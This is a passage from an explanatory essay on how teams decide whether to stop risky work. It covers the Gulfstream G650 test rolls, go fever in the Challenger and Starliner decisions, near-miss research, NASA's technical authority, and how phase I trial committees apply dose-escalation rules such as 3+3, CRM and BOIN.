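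The guidance isn't binding. The Flight Test Safety Committee calls it "best-practice recommendations" that manufacturers "may use" to write their own procedures. The NTSB can't compel a manufacturer to follow it, and the FAA told investigators that it lacked formal authority over development flights. In 2017 the committee expected a future FAA rule to require manufacturers to have safety management systems, but a company could have such a system without giving its safety officer the power to stop a test. A manufacturer can make the guidance binding on its own staff by putting it in a manual, but this only helps if managers enforce the manual. Gulfstream's senior managers knew theirs was out of date and didn't update it.

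### Whether a written rule would have stopped the tests

If Gulfstream had written down in October 2010 that any uncommanded roll would halt take-off testing until somebody explained it, the rule wouldn't have been unusual. The US Naval Test Pilot School's manual advised stopping after an unexpected result until the team had analysed and explained it, and the Air Force's test centre had a similar rule.

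The rule alone would probably have changed very little. In November the team had an explanation soon after landing, and in March it had another, which led it to suspend the take-offs. A useful rule would also have to set a standard for the explanation and name somebody outside the test team to accept or reject it. That person could have asked for a calculation showing that over-rotation, or a disturbance with the yaw damper off, would produce the recorded roll without a stall. After the accident, Gulfstream compared the forces on the aircraft with those its simulator predicted and found the stall. The NTSB concluded that the data from the two earlier flights had been enough to work out the true stall angle.

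Knowing the true stall angle might have forced the team to question the take-off speeds, though it wouldn't have corrected them. With the warning set one degree below the true stall, the stick shaker would have gone off at about 10 degrees. A pilot who kept pulling past 9 degrees to reach V2 would almost certainly have set it off and spoiled the run.

The record includes too few events to estimate a rate of false alarms. The NTSB described four rolls before the accident across three Gulfstream models. Stalls caused three of them, and Gulfstream attributed the fourth, on the GV, mainly to a crosswind at very low speed. A rule to stop after any roll of 8 degrees or more would have halted the G650's take-off tests twice in the 14 flights before the accident, correctly both times. But investigators were looking for events like the accident, and without a reporting system, smaller rolls could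 have gone unrecorded. A lower threshold might have halted testing many times because of harmless gusts.

Halting the tests in those two cases would have lost little flying time, whereas the accident stopped them for eight months. After the November roll, the team flew take-off performance tests on only two more days before a gap of nearly three months. In March it had already stopped the one-engine take-offs for 19 days. The analysis would mainly have taken engineers' time, which was scarce, and it might have led to the unwelcome conclusion that the G650 needed higher speeds and a longer runway.

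## Go fever in Challenger, Starliner and experiments

Go fever is a team's pressure on itself to proceed as planned despite signs that it should stop. The Gulfstream team that explained away two rolls seems a likely example. Researchers also use three narrower terms for behaviour that looks much the same to an observer but has other causes, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to keep to a plan after conditions have changed, and it can occur without any pressure to continue. A pilot flying toward an airport as a storm builds over it may carry on because the weather worsens gradually and no single moment seems to call for a new decision. A stop criterion helps by setting a point at which a new decision is required.

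Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. Barry Staw demonstrated it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which business students played executives allocating research money. They gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves in an earlier round. Having somebody else make the second decision would be a sensible precaution.

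Normalisation of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when a group gradually comes to accept something its own standards once treated as a fault. By the time of the go/no-go decision, nobody feels they are taking a chance. A stop criterion offers little protection if the group has already relaxed it.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida talked by telephone about the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Pairs of rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between booster segments. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch. On the coldest previous launch, with the O-rings at about 53°F, gas had blown past the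 first ring on both boosters and left jet-black soot in the grease.

The testimony comes from the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission). Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, and the company's booster programme manager, Joseph Kilminster, supported him. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection, so at that point Thiokol had vetoed the launch.

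Somebody on the line then pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, which suggested that cold wasn't the cause. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, replied that the damage on the cold flight was much worse. He couldn't quantify his concern when asked, though he and a colleague had been trying to get the data since October. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. By his own later account, the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

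Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and stayed off for thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, called for a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. At about 11 pm, Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and no one spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

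The managers did find a new argument during the break, that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them. The bigger change was in the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to defend its claim to be ready, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Thiokol could not have proved that. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held in the accident itself, so even a prediction that they would all fail would have been wrong.

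When data are inconclusive, the launch is called off if the contractor must show that it is safe, but goes ahead if the contractor must show that it is dangerous. Nobody at the teleconference announced that the burden of proof had changed, and Lund said he only noticed it several days later.

The officials with final authority over the launch never heard the argument. At about 11.30 pm Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to warn him that rough seas might delay recovery of the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. He considered them a matter that his own level of management was responsible for and had resolved. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation.

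NASA had also placed a launch constraint, a formal stop, on all later flights after gas damaged a backup O-ring on a 1985 flight. Mulloy had the power to waive the constraint and did so six times in a row, while Aldrich and his superior didn't know it existed.

### Pressure from a customer or years of habit

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer." This is close to a textbook case of go fever, with commercial pressure added.

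Vaughan disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the accident's tenth anniversary and discussed for an aviation audience in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, no one knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Since the early flights, engineers and managers at both organisations had examined each case of O-ring damage, found a technical reason to tolerate it, and treated the next, slightly worse case as within experience. In NASA's engineering culture, arguments also had to be backed by numbers. Boisjoly brought photographs and a judgement, a weak case by the usual standards of such meetings, and Marshall's managers attacked it as they would have attacked any other.

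Some of the testimony supports her. Hardy said the discussion was much like many earlier ones about flight questions, and NASA officials told the Commission that Thiokol's data "didn't hold together," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Aldrich found that the booster project hadn't logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the anomaly-tracking system. Boisjoly himself had a chart explaining why it was acceptable to keep flying in normal conditions.

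But Vaughan's explanation works better for the years before the teleconference than for the half-hour in the middle of it. Habit can explain why Mulloy kept waiving the constraint, but it explains less well why the usual burden of proof was reversed that night, as Lund and Boisjoly both testified. If Marshall had followed its habits, Thiokol would have had to show that the boosters were safe at 26°F, and it couldn't have.

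### Starliner comes home empty

NASA had a similar argument in the summer of 2024, with the opposite outcome. In June the astronauts Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams flew Boeing's Starliner capsule to the International Space Station on its first test with a crew, expecting to be away for eight to ten days. As they approached the station, five thrusters failed and the capsule could no longer move forward. Four of the thrusters started working again, and Starliner docked.

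On 24 August, after weeks of tests and meetings, NASA announced that the capsule would return without its crew, though Boeing considered it safe enough to carry them. NASA said its experts disagreed and the remaining uncertainty was too great for human spaceflight, so this time it treated doubtful data as a reason not to go ahead. The astronauts stayed for 286 days and came home in a SpaceX capsule. This alternative probably made the decision easier, since NASA could refuse Starliner and still bring them back, whereas Mulloy thought refusal might delay him by months.

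Starliner landed safely in September, though one of the crew capsule's 12 thrusters failed on the way down. The Space Review reported at the time that none of the faults would have kept the astronauts from returning safely, because a second thruster had taken over. NASA's investigators later stressed that the second thruster was the only one left for that control axis, and that losing it would have killed a crew.

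### What NASA's investigators found

NASA published the investigators' 312-page report in February 2026, and The Space Review's *We failed them* describes it in detail. The three root causes were NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's poor systems engineering, and a culture in NASA's commercial crew programme that accepted more risk to have two successful providers. The report did not list any technical fault as a root cause.

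**Schedule.** In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date, as each date slipped a little and was replaced by a new one. According to the investigators, quoted in SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, this also restricted risk reduction work. A team that expects to launch in four months, for example, won't start a nine-month thruster test, even if the launch turns out to be three years away. NASA's Office of Inspector General found that the agency had accepted Boeing's unrealistic schedules partly because it was overconfident in such an experienced company.

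Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the inquiries into those flights often stopped short of the direct cause and sometimes accepted a fault as an "unexplained anomaly." NASA then agreed to fly people with the thruster problem unresolved. This resembles Vaughan's account of the O-rings more than a rush of enthusiasm on launch day.

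The investigators interviewed 66 people, from engineers to senior managers. Some had felt during the summer that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund had described the same reversal 38 years earlier. "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed," said one person quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026). Others recalled shouting. The mission management team published no agenda, so people attended every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. The investigators collected these memories after the flight had become an embarrassment, and people who thought the meetings went fine may have had less to say. Still, when people stop raising concerns, a safeguard is lost, whatever the final decision.

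NASA never declared the thruster failures a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while the crew was in orbit. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel concluded this left NASA and Boeing staff unsure who had the authority to decide and who owned the risk. The panel now wants NASA's rules to require a prompt declaration after any event that affects crew safety. Wattles (2026) reports in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that NASA also initially let the commercial crew programme investigate itself. Isaacman has since classified the flight as a "Type A" mishap, the agency's most serious category.

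The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had been much more favourable a year earlier. Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) concluded that the programme had come under "immense internal and external pressures" and that the episode showed NASA's strong cultural foundation. The panel had sat in on the meetings, and may have judged the process partly by the good decision it produced.

The conditions for restarting are stricter than Gulfstream's were in 2011. Isaacman has ruled out flying another crew until engineers understand and correct the causes and fully qualify the propulsion system. As of June 2026, even the next uncrewed flight could have been a year away, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA Boeing committed to Starliner 1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026).

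### Near misses in the laboratory

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge a lucky escape in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). Their participants, who included students and NASA staff, each read about a project manager who, short of time, skipped a peer review and didn't investigate a possible design flaw before launching an unmanned spacecraft. Only the ending varied. The mission succeeded in one version. In another, the flaw caused a problem, and the spacecraft survived only because of where the sun happened to be. In the third, the flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and much lower after the failure.

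Another of their experiments put participants in charge of a rover on Mars. The forecast gave a 95 percent chance of a severe sandstorm, and a storm had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels, so driving on meant a 38 percent chance of losing the rover. Half the participants also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

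One might object that surviving a storm is evidence about storms. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that each storm carries a 40 percent risk or a 5 percent risk, and the rover then survives three:

- chance of surviving three storms at 40 percent risk: 0.6³ ≈ 0.22
- chance of surviving three storms at 5 percent risk: 0.95³ ≈ 0.86
- updated probability that the risk is 40 percent: 0.22 ÷ (0.22 + 0.86) ≈ 20 percent

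The engineer is right to worry less. But Dillon and Tinsley had told their participants the risk, so past luck shouldn't have mattered to them. In real testing the risk is an estimate, and the calculation is fair only if survival is all that anyone knows. If the wheels came back cracked after each storm, each of the three survivals would be a warning. The soot on the O-rings and the G650's rolls were evidence of that kind.

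How people describe a near miss also matters. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more careless about hurricanes after a near miss that looked like a disaster avoided, but not when the account made plain how close the disaster had come. Declaring a mishap promptly clarifies who is in charge, and this finding is another argument for doing so.

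These decisions were hypothetical, and nobody's career depended on them. The general tendency to judge a decision by its result seems solid. Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known 1988 experiment on this tendency with 692 people online, who again rated the same medical decision as worse when it turned out badly, but their study didn't include near misses.

### Airliners in thunderstorms

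Dale Rhoda and Margita Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory studied real decisions in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area* (1999). They matched weather radar to the tracks of airliners arriving at Dallas/Fort Worth and found nearly 2,000 encounters with storms. Crews flew through the storm in about two-thirds of them, and were more likely to do so close to the airport, after dark, when running more than 15 minutes late, or when following another aircraft.

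Radar doesn't record why crews press on. Their behavior looks like go fever, brought on by being late and nearly there, but crews close to the airport also have less room to turn, and an aircraft ahead that got through safely gives them useful information about the storm.

A simulator experiment by Douglas Wiegmann, Juliana Goh and David O'Hare (2002) separated some of these explanations. Pilots trained to fly by sight met bad weather either early or late in a cross-country flight. Those who met it early flew longer into it before turning back, and judged it to be better, than those who met it late. The opposite would be expected if the effort already invested drove pilots on. Less experienced pilots also flew further into the weather. Misreading the weather explains these results better than eagerness to arrive. Small-aircraft pilots in a simulator aren't airline crews with passengers and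 a timetable, so the experiment doesn't rule out pressure at Dallas, but it makes distance from the airport poor evidence for it.

### Cases that ended well

Accident reports are a biased sample because teams that press on and land safely aren't investigated. The Dallas figures give some idea of how much this matters. Suppose that nine out of ten storm accidents followed a decision to fly through. If crews flew through and went round equally often, flying through would be nine times as dangerous. But if two-thirds of all crews fly through, the ratio is (0.9 ÷ 0.67) ÷ (0.1 ÷ 0.33), or about 4.5, which is half as large but still a good reason to go round.

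Continuing is sometimes the safer choice. NASA's investigators praised the decision to continue docking after Starliner's thrusters failed, because backing away or returning to Earth immediately could have made the failures worse. If the capsule had struck the station, the same decision would probably have become the report's main example of go fever.

The label "go fever" can also be circular. If the only evidence for it is that the team went ahead, it doesn't explain why they did. In a French drug trial, staff dosed volunteers on 11 January 2016, the morning after one had gone into hospital. They might have been in a hurry, or they might not have known how ill he was, and these explanations call for different remedies. Better evidence has to come from before the outcome, such as a launch date that is always close or a burden of proof that shifts from one side to the other during a meeting.

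Leaving out the uneventful cases can also understate the danger. At the Challenger teleconference, the argument about temperature centered on two flights with O-ring damage, one cold and one warm, which made temperature look irrelevant. When the Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights, it found O-ring damage on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every launch below 61°F. Including those flights would have given Thiokol's engineers the number they had been looking for to support their case.

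### An engineering authority outside the programme

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing seven more astronauts, after a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the agency had repeated the error it had made with the O-rings. The board proposed an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

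NASA set up a version of this by giving selected senior engineers a warrant from the agency's chief engineer. Within about two years, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA changed to the arrangement it still uses, in which engineering, safety and medical officers work alongside each programme but report to their own chiefs. They can appeal past the programme manager, as far as the administrator, if they object to a decision.

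That is a right of appeal, and the administrator can still say no. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come off the tank. Griffin, the administrator, decided to launch. The two men put their objections in writing but didn't fight the decision, since the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery came home safely, but one safe flight isn't enough to tell whether Griffin weighed the risk correctly or was lucky. At least he had heard the objection and made the decision himself, which nobody at his level had been able to do in 1986.

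Starliner flew under the same arrangement, but Scientific American reports that staff outside Boeing and the commercial crew programme felt particularly excluded from the discussions in the summer of 2024 and had concerns about access to data. According to NASA, the safety panel listed technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges in its report for 2025.

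## How a phase I trial decides on the next dose

In cancer trials, the safety review committee usually starts from a statistical rule that turns a count of bad reactions into a recommended dose. In trials with healthy volunteers, it relies more on stopping criteria and its own judgement.

### Who sits on the committee and what they see

The committee is small, and most of its members already work on the trial. It normally includes the principal investigator and a physician from the sponsor, and often a statistician or a pharmacologist who can interpret the drug levels in the blood. Two people may be enough, as in the sutezolid trial, where the sponsor and the principal investigator decided on each dose increase together.

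Ewings, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design*, describe the committee for AGILE, a British trial that tested the antiviral drug molnupiravir in patients with COVID-19. Each cohort had six patients, four on the drug and two on standard care. The committee met after the last patient in the cohort had completed seven days of follow-up. For each dose, it received the estimated risk of a dose-limiting toxicity, the uncertainty in that estimate, and the probability that the drug added at least 30 percentage points to the risk. A dose-limiting toxicity is a side effect severe enough to count against the dose under a definition written beforehand. A second statistician repeated the analysis as a check. One of the statisticians who helped develop the method sat on the committee, and at the first meeting he and a colleague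 explained the model to the voting members.

The AGILE committee could compare patients on the drug with those on standard care. In a placebo-controlled trial, committee members may see only blinded results, so that they don't attribute every symptom to the drug. If six people in a cohort of eight receive the drug and two of the eight have raised liver enzymes, a blinded committee sees two cases in eight, but the number among the six on the drug could be two, one or none. Members can usually ask for the treatment codes, but only if the blinded results already worry them.

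Independent data monitoring committees advise the sponsors of larger trials. Their members don't run the trial, and they typically compare unblinded results between treatment groups at a few planned points. A phase I safety review committee meets after every cohort and knows the participants better, but many of its members would like the trial to continue.

### When the FDA asks for independent monitors

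In *Expansion Cohorts* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants independent monitors for first-in-human cancer trials that begin with dose escalation and then add three or more cohorts. Each added cohort has its own aim, such as testing the drug against a particular tumour, and they all recruit at the same time, before anyone knows much about the drug's side effects. Such trials have enrolled from a few hundred to more than 1,000 people, compared with the usual 20 to 80 in phase I.

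The FDA recommends that all of these trials have an independent data monitoring committee or a similar independent body. It should review every serious adverse event as it comes in and meet periodically to assess all the safety data. It should also recommend changes, such as a lower dose or the exclusion of patients at higher risk, but the sponsor decides whether to make them.

The 2018 draft guidance used the name "Independent Safety Assessment Committee", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *CROs respond* (2018). RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances on cancer trials* reports that the final version also allows an in-house committee. If a trial has no more than 90 people in the dose-finding part and 200 in all the later cohorts combined, the sponsor may use its own staff, provided that they have no other role in running the trial. These reviewers stay out of the trial's daily work but still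 have the same employer as the people running it. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't cover cancer trials that only escalate the dose.

### The 3+3 rule

Cancer trials commonly look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose whose rate of dose-limiting toxicity is acceptable. According to *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, such a toxicity is usually an adverse event of grade 3 or worse on a standard scale that runs from 1 (mild) to 5 (death). The most popular way to search for the dose is the 3+3 rule, which in its common form works like this:

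1. Give the dose to three patients.
2. If none has a dose-limiting toxicity, go up to the next dose. If two or three have one, stop.
3. If exactly one has, give the same dose to three more patients. Go up if none of the new three has a toxicity, and otherwise stop.

The maximum tolerated dose is then the one below the dose that stopped the trial.

If each patient independently has a probability *p* of a dose-limiting toxicity, the trial can move up in two ways. Either the first three patients all escape, or exactly one of them has a toxicity and the next three escape:

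chance of going up = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³ = (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)⁵

| True toxicity rate | Chance of going up |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

The rule will usually stop at a dose that harms half the patients, though about one trial in six would go higher. At a dose that harms 30 percent, a common target in cancer trials, it is about as likely to go higher as to stop. It also often stops too early. Suppose four doses have true harm rates of 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent, and the team is looking for the fourth. The chance of getting past the first three is 0.91 × 0.81 × 0.71, or about 52 percent, so nearly half of such trials would end before anyone received the right dose.

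### What no events in six people can show

A committee may overestimate how much it has learned when six people take a dose without trouble. If the true rate of trouble is *p*, the chance that all six escape it is (1 − p)⁶, which equals 5 percent when *p* ≈ 0.39. Six clean results are therefore compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to 39 percent. The limit is 63 percent with three people and 14 percent with 20, and it takes about 60 people to bring it down to 5 percent.

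In the APC148 trial, six people received the highest dose of the antibiotic compound and none had a serious adverse event. With so few people, that result alone can't rule out a serious adverse event rate of more than a third. Nobody believes the rate is that high, but the reassurance comes from animal studies, the lower doses, and blood levels that rose roughly as expected. The six people are not independent proof that the dose is safe. Milder symptoms and laboratory trends are therefore worth reviewing too, since they may show that a reaction is developing before it becomes serious.

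### A model that learns from every dose

The continual reassessment method (CRM) uses all the results so far, while the 3+3 rule uses only those at the current dose. A statistician assumes a general shape for the curve that relates dose to toxicity and updates the curve after each cohort. The next cohort gets the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target, and the trial continues until it reaches its maximum size.

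In a simplified example, the target is 30 percent and the statistician considers only three curves, all equally likely at first. The trial gives dose 2 to three patients, and one has a dose-limiting toxicity. If p is a patient's risk of such a toxicity at dose 2, the chance of this result is 3p(1 − p)², which is 24 percent under the gentle curve, 33 percent under the middle one and 44 percent under the steep one. Dividing each of these by their sum gives the curves' new probabilities, and averaging the curves with those probabilities as weights gives a new estimate for every dose. A real model uses the same kind of arithmetic but averages over a continuous range of curves.

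| | New probability | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle curve | 24% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Middle curve | 32% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 45% |
| Steep curve | 44% | 15% | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| New estimate | | 11% | 20% | 33% | 48% |

Dose 3 now has the estimated toxicity rate closest to 30 percent, so the model recommends going up, even though a patient has just had a severe reaction. This is consistent with the target, which allows about one toxicity in three patients. Many physicians would still hesitate, and I imagine most patients would too.

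### Boundaries worked out in advance

In the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN), the statistician calculates two boundaries before the trial, without fitting a dose-toxicity curve. The committee compares these boundaries with the share of patients at the current dose who have had a dose-limiting toxicity. If the share is at or below the lower boundary, the next cohort gets a higher dose. If it is above the upper boundary, the next cohort gets a lower dose. Otherwise, the dose stays the same.

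Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*, give the formulas. By default the design treats 0.6 times the target as too low a rate and 1.4 times the target as too high. For a target of 30 percent, these are 18 and 42 percent:

- lower boundary = ln(0.82 ÷ 0.70) ÷ ln[(0.30 × 0.82) ÷ (0.18 × 0.70)] ≈ 0.236
- upper boundary = ln(0.70 ÷ 0.58) ÷ ln[(0.42 × 0.70) ÷ (0.30 × 0.58)] ≈ 0.358

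At the lower boundary, the results are equally probable under true toxicity rates of 18 and 30 percent, and at the upper boundary they are equally probable under rates of 30 and 42 percent. *Adaptive design for identifying maximum tolerated dose early to accelerate dose-finding trial* uses the example of six patients. If one has a toxicity, the rate is 17 percent and the dose goes up. If two do, the rate is 33 percent and the dose stays the same. Three toxicities would make the rate 50 percent, and the dose would go down.

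Under BOIN, a trial also drops a dose and all higher ones once at least three patients have received that dose and there is a more than 95 percent probability that its true toxicity rate exceeds the target. For a 30 percent target, three toxicities in three patients or four in six are enough to drop the dose.

The designs can disagree about the same three patients. Here they are at dose 2 of the earlier example:

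| Toxicities in three patients | 3+3 | Three-curve model | BOIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up | Up | Up |
| 1 | Three more at the same dose | Up | Same dose |
| 2 | Stop | Same dose | Down |

In a 2021 *Determination Letter* to the statistician Ying Yuan, the FDA found BOIN fit for purpose in phase I dose finding. Its reviewers warned that the method may be inaccurate for drugs whose side effects appear late and for drug combinations, where a higher dose isn't always more toxic.

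### Which design finds the right dose

Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics*, simulated trials with five doses, up to 30 patients and a target toxicity rate of 30 percent. The 3+3 rule picked the right dose 35 percent of the time, and CRM and BOIN about 60 percent. But the 3+3 rule was safer for the patients in the trial, because CRM gave doses above the right one to a further 15 percent of patients and BOIN to a further 11 percent.

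Liu and Yuan, who worked on this study, also developed BOIN, so independent figures are useful. In *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, Samantha Hinsley of Cancer Research UK's trials unit in Glasgow compared 3+3 with CRM for trials with only three doses and at most 18 patients. The 3+3 rule chose the correct dose 46 percent of the time on average, and CRM did so between 36 and 49 percent of the time, depending on the cohort size and the model's assumptions. With poor assumptions and an unfavorable scenario, CRM's accuracy fell to about 10 percent. The advantage of using a model seems real when there are many doses to choose from, but doubtful when there are few.

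Evidence from real trials, however, suggests that more patients receive overdoses under 3+3 than under a modified continual reassessment method (CRM). *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials* reviewed 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs. On average, nine patients per trial received more than the maximum tolerated dose under 3+3, compared with four under the modified CRM. But only six of the trials used the modified CRM, and their teams may have been more careful in other ways, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference.

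No design does well with so few patients. Before the trial, the AGILE team simulated its model, which identified the right dose in 50 to 66 percent of runs, depending on which dose was right. The theoretical maximum was 75 to 94 percent.

Park and colleagues found that 42 of 45 published cancer trials still used 3+3 or a variant of it. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* attributes this mainly to clinicians and statisticians not knowing how to apply the newer designs. A committee can also apply the 3+3 rules without a statistician present.

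### Healthy volunteers

A cancer patient with no other treatment may reasonably accept a 30 percent risk of a severe side effect, but nobody would set that risk as a target for a healthy person who gains nothing medically from the drug. Trials with healthy volunteers therefore rarely use a formula to search for a maximum tolerated dose. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* mentions that statisticians have proposed models for such trials, but these trials usually have a planned series of doses, a few stop criteria and a committee with wide discretion within those limits.

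The criteria go by severity and count. The European Medicines Agency expects dosing to stop after one serious adverse reaction, or after two severe ones in the same cohort. "Serious" refers to the consequences, such as a stay in hospital or a threat to life, and "severe" to the intensity, so a blinding migraine that passes can be severe without being serious. If six people in a cohort receive the drug, the chance of meeting each criterion is as follows:

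| True rate of the reaction | At least one in six (serious) | At least two in six (severe) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 3% |
| 10% | 47% | 11% |
| 20% | 74% | 34% |
| 30% | 88% | 58% |

A drug that causes a severe reaction in one person in five would pass the second criterion about two times in three. The decision therefore depends heavily on the judgment of the committee, which can hold the dose after a single severe reaction or several moderate ones.

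Even the firm criteria depend on judgement. An adverse event counts as a reaction only if a physician decides it is at least possibly related to the drug. A healthy 25-year-old who faints after a blood test may have reacted to the drug or to the needle. "At least possibly" is rightly a low threshold, but a physician who is sure the needle caused the faint can still leave it out of the count.

### The case for rules and the case for judgement

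The best argument for a dosing rule, as for any stop criterion, is that the team writes it before there is pressure to continue. If the protocol says that two toxicities in three patients end the escalation, nobody has to argue for stopping. A similar rule would have helped Thiokol's engineers the night before the Challenger launch. A rule also helps protect against misreading luck. At a dose with a 30 percent risk of toxicity, three patients in a row will escape it about a third of the time, and a committee may take that for a success, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did with near misses. A written rule at least fixes in advance how much weight to give three patients without toxicity. If a volunteer is hurt later, the committee can also show what it had agreed to do before it knew the outcome.

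The argument for judgement is that a rule covers only the toxicities its writers chose to count. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials using the time-to-event continual reassessment method* gives the example of severe difficulty in swallowing during combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy for lung cancer, which is so common that trials usually don't count it as a dose-limiting toxicity. If every patient at one dose developed it, none of those cases would count, but a sensible team would conclude that the dose was too high.

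In the AGILE trial, one patient took only two of the ten planned doses, for reasons unrelated to toxicity. The protocol counted this patient as having had no toxicity, which made the drug look slightly safer than the evidence justified. After someone noticed the problem, the statisticians ran the model three times, counting the patient as having no toxicity, counting the patient as having a toxicity, and leaving the patient out. This showed the committee that the choice made little difference.

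Models can also fail to stop a trial when physicians would probably find the decision easy. In one of AGILE's simulated scenarios, even the lowest dose caused dose-limiting toxicities in half the patients, but the model stopped the trial only 70 percent of the time.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much of the judgement goes into writing the rule. AGILE's clinicians decided before the trial that an added risk of 20 percentage points was an acceptable target for patients with a potentially severe illness and few treatments, and that more than 30 points was unacceptable. These were medical and moral choices, and the model only applied them. The remaining question is how far the committee may change its mind once the results are in.

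### How often committees depart from the rule

Published trial reports give little detail about how dose decisions were made. Park and colleagues found that 57 of 102 cancer trials didn't report how many patients were in each cohort. In the other 45, about a quarter of the cohorts (85 of 331) differed from the planned size, and only ten trials kept to the plan throughout. None of the reports explained how or why the deviations occurred.

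These figures concern the number of patients, which a committee can change without overriding the dose decision. A team might add a fourth patient because it is unsure about a side effect, or go ahead with two because the third dropped out. In the simulations, such deviations lowered the accuracy of CRM and BOIN by less than one percentage point. The 3+3 rule doesn't cover most of them, so the team has to improvise.

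*Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* compares each dose decision in one trial with the 3+3 rule. The trial tested quercetin, a plant compound, in 52 cancer patients, and the investigators departed from the rule four times. They twice raised the dose after a cohort with a dose-limiting toxicity, kept it at 1,400 mg per square metre after toxicities in two successive cohorts at that dose, and then lowered it after a cohort that had none. The first three departures were less cautious than the rule. The last looks more cautious, though it may have been a late response to the earlier toxicities.

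One trial isn't enough to estimate how often committees override their rules, and the investigators may have had good reasons that the dose records don't show. In AGILE, the committee could choose a different dose from the model's, but no patient had a dose-limiting toxicity, so the trial doesn't show how its members would behave under pressure. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence whether committees that override their rules do so mainly out of caution or eagerness, or whether patients are better off for it. Investigators could answer this with little extra work by publishing the recommended dose, the chosen dose and the reason for the choice for each cohort.

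### Judgement that may only hold back

One compromise lets the committee choose a lower dose than the rule allows, or wait longer, but never go higher or faster. The committee can still react to a problem the rule ignores, such as trouble swallowing, but it can't talk itself into exceeding a limit late at night.

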